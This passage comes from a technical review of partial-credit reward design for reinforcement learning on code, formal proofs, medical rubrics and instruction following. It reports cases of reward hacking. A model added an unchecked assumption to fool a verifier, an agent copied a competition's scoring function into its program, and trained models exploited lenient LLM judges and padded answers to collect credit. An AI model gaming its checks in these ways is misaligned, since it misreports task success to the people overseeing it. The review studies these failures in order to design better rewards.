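In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree that the ordinary pass rate is a poor reward but argue that a better weighting can fix it. They say the pass rate fails because most test suites consist largely of easy tests. On 53 percent of the problems in TACO, a programming dataset, more than 90 percent of the tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B, meaning that over 80 percent of its programs passed each one. A program can therefore earn an above-average score by passing a few more easy tests, without doing any better on the hard ones.

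Their method recalculates the weight of each test from the model's current attempts. If a share *ρ* of the attempts passes test *j*, and *N* counts the tests with similar pass rates, the weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{N(\rho_j)},$$

apart from a small constant that keeps the division stable. The numerator gives more credit for difficult tests, with *α* controlling how much more. The denominator stops a large number of similar tests from dominating the total.

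Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard test. Program A fails only the hard test, while Program B passes the hard test but fails two easy ones because of a small bug. Their ordinary pass rates are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. If the nine easy tests share a total weight of 1 and the hard test also has a weight of 1, A earns 1 and B earns about 1.78. The denominator alone reverses the ranking, before the numerator adds any extra credit for difficulty.

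The method also adds a separate reward for passing every test. The table shows pass@1 on Codeforces problems for versions of Qwen3-8B that could make up to four attempts and see the test results after each one.

| Reward | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2 |
| Weighted by difficulty and number of similar tests | 37.6 |
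| Full-pass reward only, within the new method | 34.7 |
| Both weightings plus the full-pass reward | 40.4 |

The full method beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points, but about three of those points came from other changes. It doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and it can give a slightly lower reward to solutions that need more attempts. Partial credit alone raised the score from 34.7 to 40.4. Codeforces showed the largest improvement of the benchmarks. When the model trained and answered with only one attempt per problem, the full method beat binary GRPO by an average of 1.3 points across the benchmarks.

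These results are more consistent with those of Li and colleagues than they first appear. In both studies, rewarding the ordinary pass rate did no better than a binary reward. Li and colleagues also tried giving difficult tests more weight, which did not help, but they fixed the weights before training and did not add a separate reward for a full solution. Either difference could explain why the newer method worked.

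The evidence that models did not exploit the new reward is indirect. The benchmarks give credit only for complete solutions, so scores would have fallen if an exploit had replaced working programs. The models may still have learned to write some programs that passed particular tests but had no chance of passing the rest.

### Credit for part of a proof

Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A program verifier checks whether the program meets a formal specification for every possible input. It breaks this task into smaller statements to prove, called proof obligations. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models partial credit for the obligations their programs satisfied.

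If a function searches a list for a number, its specification might require that any position it returns is the first one holding that number. To prove this, the verifier also needs a loop invariant, a fact that remains true each time the loop repeats. Here the useful invariant is that the number is not among the entries already checked. In one of the paper's tasks, the model receives a correct program and writes only proof annotations like this one. In the other, it writes both the program and the proof.

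The obligations fall into five categories, such as correct results, safe use of memory and loops that eventually stop. For each category, the reward measures the share of obligations that the verifier does not report as failed. Ω is the weighted average of these shares, and a submission's score is

$$s = \Omega - [\text{specification changed}] - 3\,[\text{proof assumed}] + 2\,[\text{complete valid proof}].$$

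Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise. An honest partial proof earns between 0 and 1, while a complete proof earns between 2 and 3. A submission that makes the verifier assume what needed to be proved earns at most −2, which is worse than submitting nothing.

The largest improvement came on a set of formal models based on changes to real Python projects. Training raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on problems outside the training set from 3.1 to 68.8 percent when the model had to supply only the proof annotations. This before-and-after comparison does not show how much partial credit contributed. The researchers compared partial credit with a binary reward on DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny.

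| Task | Before training | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the proof | 67.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Write the program and the proof | 66.1 | 71.0 | 93.5 |

The figures for all the trained models come from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. Both rewards had this advantage, however, and the 22.5-point gap on the second task is the strongest result in favour of partial credit for code. It is less clear why partial credit helped so little on the first task. The model started with almost the same success rate on both tasks, so a difference in how rare full solutions were overall does not explain it.

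Ma and colleagues checked for exploitation more thoroughly than the other researchers. They counted the obligations before the model submitted anything, so it could not improve its score by adding easy ones. The invariant "true", for example, holds in every loop but earns nothing. They also gave a score of 0 to programs that do not compile, because such programs produce no failed obligations and would otherwise receive full marks for Ω.

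Two other weaknesses required changes to the scoring. When all five categories had equal weight, a program with empty invariants and no proof of its main result could score about as well as one that proved a simple case, so the researchers gave the main result more weight. For the proof-writing task, they also tested whether a submission could prove hidden facts taken from a reference proof. In an early design, programs with deliberately empty invariants passed most of these tests because the verifier could use the hidden facts to help prove those same facts. Testing each fact in isolation cut the pass rate to about a third of its earlier level.

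The checks also caught an exploit during the experiments. The model faced a specification that no program could satisfy and added an unchecked assumption. The verifier then reported that every obligation had been met, but a separate audit found the assumption and penalized the submission.

### Credit for reaching a stage

Another approach gives a program credit for how far it gets before it fails. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) designed such a reward after studying how models fail at programming problems. Roughly 60 percent of the failed programs printed a wrong answer and 25 percent printed nothing, often because they computed a result but never displayed it. Under their reward, a program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

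A program that prints only "0" therefore earns 0.6, three times as much as it earned in the Lua experiment. Solving the whole problem would add only 0.4. A score for avoiding insecure code makes up 40 percent of the complete reward. Since printing "0" poses no security risk, this program would earn 0.76 out of 1 in total.

The experiment was too small to show whether the model learned to exploit this. On 20 test problems, the model wrote valid syntax 60 percent of the time after two phases of reinforcement learning, up from 45 percent. The trained model passed at least one test on one problem, while the starting model passed none. Two other training runs reduced the share of valid programs to 15 and 25 percent. The experiment included no comparison with a binary reward and no check for exploitation. The reported average rewards of 0.40 and 0.41 are lower than the formula implies for models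 that write valid syntax this often, so the evaluation may have used a different score.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used much smaller steps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for competitions on Kaggle, a website where people build models to make predictions from data. A program that failed completely scored −10, and a failing program gained 0.1 for each stage it reached, such as loading the data or training a model. A program that produced a valid submission received its competition score, generally between −1 and 1. A valid submission therefore generally scored at least eight points more than a program that only reached several stages.

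To detect the stages, a separate copy of the language model, which did not change during training, inserted print statements into each program, and software searched the output for the resulting messages. Yang and colleagues used a separate copy because a model that wrote its own progress messages could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything. This reduces the risk but may not remove it, because the program being graded writes to the same output and could in principle print a matching message.

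The researchers compared training with and without this partial credit on three competitions. They left the partial credit out of the scores they plotted, so those scores reflect only performance on the task. With partial credit, average scores rose faster and settled earlier. In one image-classification competition, a run without it never produced a valid submission. The paper's headline result, an average improvement of 22 percent over the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 12 tasks, also depends on two other changes to the training method, so it does not measure the effect of partial credit alone.

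The same work describes a shortcut that the model learned without partial credit. The task was to find the phrase in a tweet that supports a given sentiment. The model wrote the competition's scoring function into its program and used it to search the test input for a phrase, instead of training a predictor. A reward without partial credit can still be exploited if the final score has a loophole.

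### What separates the successes from the failures

In all of these experiments, software rather than a language model decided whether a program had earned partial credit. An accurate check alone does not prevent exploitation, because a check for whether a program runs will correctly pass one that just prints "0". The check also has to test something a trivial program cannot do. Ma and colleagues came closest to this by fixing the obligations in advance and trying out deliberately empty proofs.

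The credited step also has to lead toward a full solution. A program can pass many tests with a method that will never pass the rest, as the grid example shows. Proof obligations may be less vulnerable to this because they apply to every input. A program that works only on small or familiar cases cannot be proved correct. It can still earn credit for the less important obligations, so the weights matter.

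The more successful designs also gave a separate reward for finishing. Wang and colleagues added one for passing every test, Ma and colleagues added two points for a complete proof, and Yang and colleagues left a large gap in reward between the last stage and a valid submission. The ordinary pass rate has no such bonus, so the last test is worth no more than any other. A large gap is not enough, though. In the Lua experiment, the model learned to collect partial credit even though a full solution earned five times as much. Under GRPO, a bonus for full solutions has no effect on groups that contain none, and in those groups dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a small reward for partial credit.

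How much partial credit can help depends on how often full solutions appear. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 60 to 70 percent of groups gave no signal under the binary reward, so partial credit had more room to help than it would if most groups already contained both successes and failures. An average success rate can hide this difference, because a model that solves two-thirds of its problems may solve some every time and others never. Partial credit can still help with the problems it never solves.

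Binary rewards can work even when successes are extremely rare. Before training in Fortran, the model in *Agnostics* wrote a correct program in only 158 of about 170,000 attempts (0.09 percent). If those successes were spread evenly, only about 3 percent of groups of 32 would contain one. Training with a binary reward still raised the model's LiveCodeBench score in Fortran from about 0 to 15 percent. To help the model get started, the researchers added advice about common Fortran mistakes to the prompt, which made successes slightly more frequent without rewarding wrong answers.

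The same binary method did not improve two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, possibly because the problems were too hard for them. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested their 0.2 tier only on the larger Qwen model in Lua, where the binary reward already worked. Their results show that partial credit can hurt a model that already learns without it, but not whether a better-designed tier would have helped the smaller models start learning.

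## Checklists in which easy criteria make up for essential ones

Software can test a program, but rewards for medical advice and most writing depend on a judge and a checklist. If the score is the sum of points for each criterion, a response that misses the essential one can make up the lost credit by meeting a few easy ones.

### The same price for easy and hard criteria

Suppose that a model meets criterion *j* with probability *p*, and that *W* is the total weight of the rubric. The expected reward under the normalized weighted sum is

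$$E[r] = \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\, p_j.$$

A small increase in one of the probabilities therefore raises the expected score by *w*/*W* times that increase. This rate depends only on the criterion's weight, not on how hard the criterion is or what else the response gets right or wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 paper, prints part of a training rubric for responses to someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. A response earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs and 8 points for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the person has just said. Choosing the right warning signs takes medical knowledge, but almost any language model can learn to restate the question every time. A model that lacks the medical knowledge can therefore raise its score more easily by restating the question.

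Giving essential criteria larger weights helps only up to a point. A response can make up for missing a criterion unless that criterion weighs more than all the others combined, and only one criterion in a rubric can meet that condition.

### What additive scoring did to medical answers

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics. They trained for 300 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt. They repeated every main experiment three times and averaged the results.

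They then scored the models on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage uses the criteria written for each conversation and resembles what training rewards. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians wrote and agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the appropriateness criteria. Its agreement with individual physicians was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.65 among physicians themselves. The gap was wider on the criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

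Additive training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training, its appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates. Two judges from different companies compared the answers without a rubric, and both usually preferred the untrained model's, a reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues had found before.

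The shortest prompts show the problem best. One user writes only, "My baby has a fever." To meet the first of two physician criteria, the response must recommend care urgently enough, without causing alarm or burying the referral in text. To meet the second, it must either find out what would make this an emergency or explain what to do in each case. The additively trained model wrote 10,890 characters, and the judge marked both criteria unmet.

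The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. Halving the maximum response length made answers 42 percent shorter but barely changed appropriateness, which went from 26.0 to 27.1. Appropriateness also failed to improve, at 25.3, when the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests.

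### Paying for groups of criteria

The alternative is conjunctive scoring, which the researchers tried in two forms. In the simpler form, they kept the wording of every criterion and told the judge that all the criteria in a group must hold.

The other form is their own method, Protocol-level Rubrics (ProRubric). A language model sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, and rewrites each group as one description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the response fail the group whatever else it contains. In the car accident example, the 32 criteria become four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the expected examination and tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). A response fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

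Grouping changes which improvements earn the most. If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, group *k*, with total weight *W* with subscript *k*, adds the following to the expected reward:

$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \in k} p_j.$$

The rate for improving criterion *i* is the derivative with respect to its probability:

$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j.$$

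The criterion's own weight has disappeared. What it earns now depends on how likely the response is to meet the rest of the group.

In a hypothetical group of four equally weighted criteria, a model meets each of the three easy ones 90 percent of the time and the essential one 20 percent of the time. The table gives each criterion's rate as a share of the group's weight.

| | Additive | Grouped |
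|---|---|---|
| Each easy criterion | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Essential criterion | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Within a group, these rates are inversely proportional to the probabilities, so a given increase in probability earns the most on the criterion that the model meets least often. Always meeting the three easy criteria would raise the chance of completing the group from 15 to only 20 percent, while always meeting the essential one would raise it to 73 percent.

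The same multiplication makes it harder to train a model that is weak at everything. If a group has eight criteria and the model meets each one independently half the time, it completes the group once in 256 attempts on average, so the reward is sparse. The reward gained per unit increase in the probability of meeting one criterion falls from 0.125, when each criterion earns separate credit, to 0.008.

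Strict grouping can also penalize a small omission as heavily as a large one. In the car-accident rubric, a response that leaves out the advice not to eat or drink fails the emergency group, even if it tells the person to go to hospital at once. It would earn no more from that group than a response that tells the person to wait.

In the experiments, the judge returned one verdict for each group, and no code multiplied separate verdicts together, so the formula idealizes how the judge behaves. The formula predicts that training should complete groups that lack only one criterion sooner than groups that lack several. This happened with ProRubric, but it also happened under the additive reward, which limits how much the formula explains.

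### Checking the incentive before training

A reward's incentives can be seen before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions in ways that imitate what trained models do, and recorded how each reward changed. The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Additive | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
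| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the additive reward, an answer scores about six points higher if it drops its key advice and adds an empty mention of some relevant item. Grouping removes the credit for the mention, but it doesn't penalize the needless test, because no criterion forbids one. The failure clauses in ProRubric cover this case.

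Deleting the key advice lowers none of the three rewards by much. Under ProRubric, the loss is about as large as the gain from an empty mention, so making both edits leaves the reward roughly unchanged. The loss is probably small because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group of criteria and had no credit there to lose. A strict group therefore discourages leaving out essential advice only once the model can meet the group's other criteria.

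### Grouping without binary verdicts

The table shows the smaller model's results after training with each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist, one rating from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
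| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the appropriateness lost in additive training. The optimizer and the wording of the criteria stayed the same, so this is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused part of the loss.

These results are weaker evidence for binary scoring. When the judge could give each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, the model did about as well as with pass-or-fail verdicts. The half-point gap is much smaller than the variation between runs. A single rating of the whole checklist, which resembles the best method in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, allows even more partial credit, and it matched ProRubric without any regrouping. On the larger model it scored slightly higher, at 47.6 against 45.8. In all the successful rewards, the judge considers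 several criteria together before giving any credit. The researchers do not claim that requiring every criterion in a group to be met is the better rule.

The version with a single group comes closest to fully binary scoring, because a response either passes the whole rewritten checklist or scores zero. Between 63 and 66 percent of its sampled groups of responses received identical rewards, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. Appropriateness did not fall, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, as one would expect from a weaker training signal.

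### Why appropriateness stayed below the untrained model

Every model the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on a rubric reward scored lower than the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric reduced the loss from 28 points to 17. The untrained model scored higher partly because it wrote short, cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria, but a loss this large is hard to dismiss as a side effect of better coverage.

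One cause is that ProRubric still adds its groups' points together, so a response to the car-accident question that fails only the emergency group keeps 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent. Extra material also still earns credit. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Its answer to the message about the baby's fever was 5,277 characters long, although the judge marked both physician criteria as met.

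The rubrics also lacked a criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. When the researchers added the same criterion for this to every checklist, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under additive scoring, nearly as much as grouping had raised it, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The comparison favors the new criterion because it is close to what the physician criteria measure. Still, the result suggests that a missing criterion can do as much harm as a bad way of adding up the existing ones.

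A strong penalty for departing from the original model also preserved appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the model from learning. With this penalty, ProRubric reached 53.6, and coverage rose only to 28.4.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, did better than any of the rewards. The examples came from RubricHub, which kept the response with the highest rubric score out of six for each prompt. The fine-tuned model reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, with coverage similar to ProRubric's. However, the larger model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The same kind of rubric score did no comparable damage here, perhaps because choosing among six finished responses puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of updates toward whatever it rewards.

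The harm also varied by subject. On a separate set of general appropriateness criteria, additive training lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in creative and professional writing. In science, mentioning something without substance earned no credit, because the criteria required things like a derivation. Appropriateness still fell because the model added correct material that nobody had asked for.

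Letting some criteria make up for others can be desirable. On ResearchQA, where a good answer surveys a field broadly, the additive reward scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. A missing detail in a literature survey is a small loss that other details can reasonably offset, unlike a missing emergency referral.

### All-or-nothing rewards for following instructions

Compensation also seems wrong for requests with many explicit instructions, since a user who asks for seven things usually wants all seven. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations containing such requests, with about six to ten criteria each on average. A response passes only if it meets every criterion. He, Li and colleagues also trained the model Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards: an all-or-nothing reward, a fractional reward equal to the share of criteria met, and a hybrid that averages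 the two.

The table shows the percentage of responses that passed in each part of the benchmark.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

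Stricter rewards have higher reported averages, but only because of what looks like an error in the hybrid's average. The printed figure repeats the first of the hybrid's three scores, which average 52.8. With the corrected number, the hybrid falls slightly behind the fractional reward.

The results also differ across parts of the benchmark. Training with the fractional reward made the model worse at following complex instructions, but it produced the best score, by eight points, on instructions from earlier turns. No simple account of compensation predicts both results, and random variation between training runs may explain some of the difference.

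He and colleagues suggest that the all-or-nothing reward performed better because the benchmark applies the same strict standard, and because the judge's mistakes on individual criteria make the fractional reward noisier. The second explanation is less convincing. With eight criteria, one wrong verdict changes the fractional reward by an eighth, but it can change the all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0.

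A second comparison helps separate these possibilities. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trained three smaller models with each reward and reported, for AdvancedIF, both the share of responses that met every criterion and the average share of criteria met.

| Model | Every criterion met: fractional reward | Every criterion met: all-or-nothing | Criteria met: fractional reward | Criteria met: all-or-nothing |
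|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 47.3 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 | 32.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

The all-or-nothing and fractional rewards gave such similar results on both the strict score and the average share of criteria met that neither has a clear advantage. The fractional reward did not lead on the average share, as it should have if the all-or-nothing reward won only because it matched the strict score. The rewards differed more in stability. Fractional training of the Llama model broke down partway, and on another instruction benchmark, MulDimIF, that model scored 56.9 with the fractional reward and 66.8 with the all-or-nothing one. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, because two responses that meet entirely different halves of a checklist earn the same fractional reward, and the score alone doesn't indicate which half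 to keep.

### When fractional credit works

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue for the fractional reward. Their training prompts have 10 to 40 criteria each, so even the strongest models rarely meet them all. A response that meets 28 of 30 criteria should earn more than one that meets 15, they reason, but an all-or-nothing reward gives both zero.

After training on about 900 prompts written by experts, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 met an average of 73.4 percent of the criteria on new prompts of the same kind, up from 57.9 percent. This nearly matched a Qwen3 model about 60 times as large that had not received this training. The share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion also rose, from 28.2 to 36.6 percent. A model can therefore learn to complete whole checklists more often from a reward that gives partial credit.

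The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence for fractional credit. It was a single training run with no all-or-nothing reward for comparison, so the improvement may have come more from the expert prompts than from the fractional reward. AdvancedIF is also a less independent test than it seems, because Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, the data company that supplied the people who wrote its prompts and rubrics.

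Differences in difficulty may explain why these results differ from those of He and colleagues. Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of AdvancedIF before training. If it did similarly well on the training prompts, an all-or-nothing reward would have produced a useful mixture of successes and failures. The small Qwen model met 57.9 percent of the criteria on prompts that typically had 19. If it met each criterion independently, it would have met all 19 about three times in 100,000 attempts. Criteria are not independent, so the true rate was probably higher, but an all-or-nothing reward would still have given the model very little to learn from.

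The criteria also differ from those in the medical rubrics. Mehta and colleagues had experts restate what the user wanted before writing any criteria, and make each criterion the smallest unit that was still meaningful. They warn that splitting criteria further can give credit to answers that are confidently wrong but resemble correct ones. Writing criteria this way should leave fewer easy points for a model to collect, although they did not test its effect separately.

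### Gates and prerequisites

A gate is a condition that cancels the credit from other criteria if the response doesn't meet it. Gates are a compromise between strict and fractional scoring, because a response must get the essential points right before it can earn partial credit for the rest.

In the chest-pain example from the first section, grouping the two emergency criteria put Response B, which advises going to hospital by car, ahead of Response A, which advises calling an ambulance. If advising the call is a gate instead, Response A keeps its 4/7 and the other three responses drop to 0. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +1.7 and each of the others −0.6, so training moves toward advising people to call for help. However, the reward no longer distinguishes between advice to drive to hospital at once and advice to rest until the morning. If no response in the group had mentioned an ambulance,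 all of them would have scored 0, and the model would have learned nothing about which was safer.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a more forgiving gate to train models that answer questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is

$$r = m \sum_k w_k\, s_k,$$

where each score *s* lies between 0 and 1. The gate *m* is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A response can therefore fall somewhat short on one essential point and still earn most of its credit. Repetitive or mixed-language responses also lose everything.

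Before applying the gate, the method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of responses to make small differences visible. If all the responses pass a set threshold but their scores differ, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. A response with the lowest scores on two essential criteria then earns nothing, even though it passed the threshold on both.

Compared with a reward that checks only the final answer, this reward raised the average score on 15 image benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with one training set, from 76.4 to 78.1 with a second and from 77.4 to 78.2 with a third. The untrained model scored 73.5. The gains are small but consistent, and they come from the whole method, which also uses programs to check many criteria and hides the correct answers from the model that reads the response. No experiment removed only the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

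A gate can also guard against specific errors instead of omissions. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models on image tasks, lists common mistakes, such as describing an object that is not in the picture, alongside the criteria that earn credit. A confirmed mistake cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rest of the rubric. An ordinary negative weight would only subtract a fixed amount, which the model could recover by adding correct details.

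Some criteria matter only if the response has met another one first. For example, advice to unlock the front door for the ambulance crew is of little use if the answer never says to call an ambulance. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases with a graph that records which criteria depend on which. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scoring the criteria separately lets a response earn credit for a criterion without meeting its prerequisite, and the graph suppresses that credit.

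In a simple version with one prerequisite, of weight *a*, and one dependent criterion, of weight *b*, the expected reward before normalization is

$$a\,p_1 + b\,p_1\,p_2,$$

where the first probability is the chance of meeting the prerequisite and the second is the chance of meeting the dependent criterion. Improving the prerequisite earns *a* plus *b* times the second probability, so it always earns something and earns more as the model gets better at the rest. Improving the dependent criterion earns *b* times the first probability, which is close to nothing while the model usually misses the prerequisite. Unlike a strict group, this design still gives partial credit to a response that gets only the essential point right. It requires someone to record the dependencies for every rubric, however, which is the work that ProRubric's broad groups avoid.

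## Judges that give full credit for partly met requirements

Groups, gates and prerequisites only work if the judge enforces them. When a criterion asks for two things and the judge passes a response that contains only one, the response gets full credit for partial work, even though the rubric allows only a yes or a no.

### A tier that nobody wrote

One criterion in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied requires two statements about pregnancy: that blood plasma increases more than red cell mass (part A), and that this dilutes the blood (part B). Suppose that a model includes each part independently, with probabilities *p* with subscript *A* and *p* with subscript *B*. The judge always passes a response with both parts, and passes one with only part A with probability *c*. If part B alone never passes, the expected credit is

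$$p_A\,p_B + c\,p_A\,(1 - p_B).$$

When *c* is 0, the criterion is binary in practice. Otherwise, part A alone earns *c* on average, as if the rubric had a partial-credit tier worth *c*. The table shows the rate at which expected credit rises with the probability of including each part, for a model that includes part A 90 percent of the time and part B 20 percent.

| | Strict judge (*c* = 0) | Lenient judge (*c* = 0.7) |
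|---|---|---|
| Part A | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Part B | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The strict judge, like strict grouping, pushes the model to add the part it usually omits, while under the lenient judge the model gains most by perfecting the part it already includes. A written tier of 0.7 would have the same effect on average as the lenient judge, but a designer could see and change it. The size of the hidden tier depends on the judge and the response's wording, and a model can learn which wording raises it.

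### Training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. In each subject they did two runs that differed only in the judge, which was weak in one (GPT-4o-mini) and strong in the other (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

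Even before training, the weak judge was too lenient more often than too strict. In science, 19.8 percent of its verdicts were passes that the panel's majority rejected, and 4.4 percent were failures that the majority would have passed.

To follow these errors over time, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, every 25 updates on 300 test prompts:

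$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine (%) | Agreement with panel, science (%) | Exploitation rate, medicine (%) | Exploitation rate, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | rose from 39 to 65 | rose from 63 to 75 |
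| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no model on the panel marked as met. Versions of Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so using a larger model did not avoid the problem.

The exploitation rate can rise because false credits multiply or because real improvements run out. The panel's scores levelled off under the weak judge, so a lack of further real improvement probably explains part of the rise. HealthBench scores give separate evidence of harm. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Both models ended above their starting point, so on this benchmark the weak-judge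 run counts as reward hacking only under the looser definition.

The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored between 79 and 82 on a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and science experts, which gives passes and failures equal weight. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored about 75. The panel therefore agrees with the experts more than the weak judge does, but no more than the strong judge does, so some of the exploitation measured under the strong judge may be the panel's error.

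### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations.

| Error | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Passing a compound criterion that the response only partly meets | 36.0 |
| Treating unstated content as if the response had stated it | 34.6 |
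| Accepting a related idea or a vaguer statement | 29.4 |

The first row covers 32.9 percent of all cases, and most of its errors involved a response that met one condition and missed another. In another 16.6 percent, from the second row, the response made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required. These two groups make up about half of the false credits, which means that about half rewarded part of what the criterion asked for.

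The judges already had instructions to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so an instruction alone does not stop judges from giving full credit for partly met requirements. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Because these proportions cover only the errors, they do not show how often a judge errs on compound criteria. Graders of mathematical proofs can be too generous in a similar way.

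### Credit for missing content

Some responses earn credit without meeting any part of a requirement. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only said that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

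To test how much such credit depends on content, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training, each in two ways. One edit deleted everything a chosen criterion required but kept the general statements. The other deleted general statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit for the criterion.

| Judge | Required content deleted (%) | General statements deleted (%) |
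|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

Deleting the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did. The figures probably overstate how often judges err in general, because the test starts with responses that had already earned credit and so over-represents criteria on which the judge is lenient. The test also relies on GPT-5.5 to delete all the required content. Even so, the 0.7 in the lenient-judge example is plausible.

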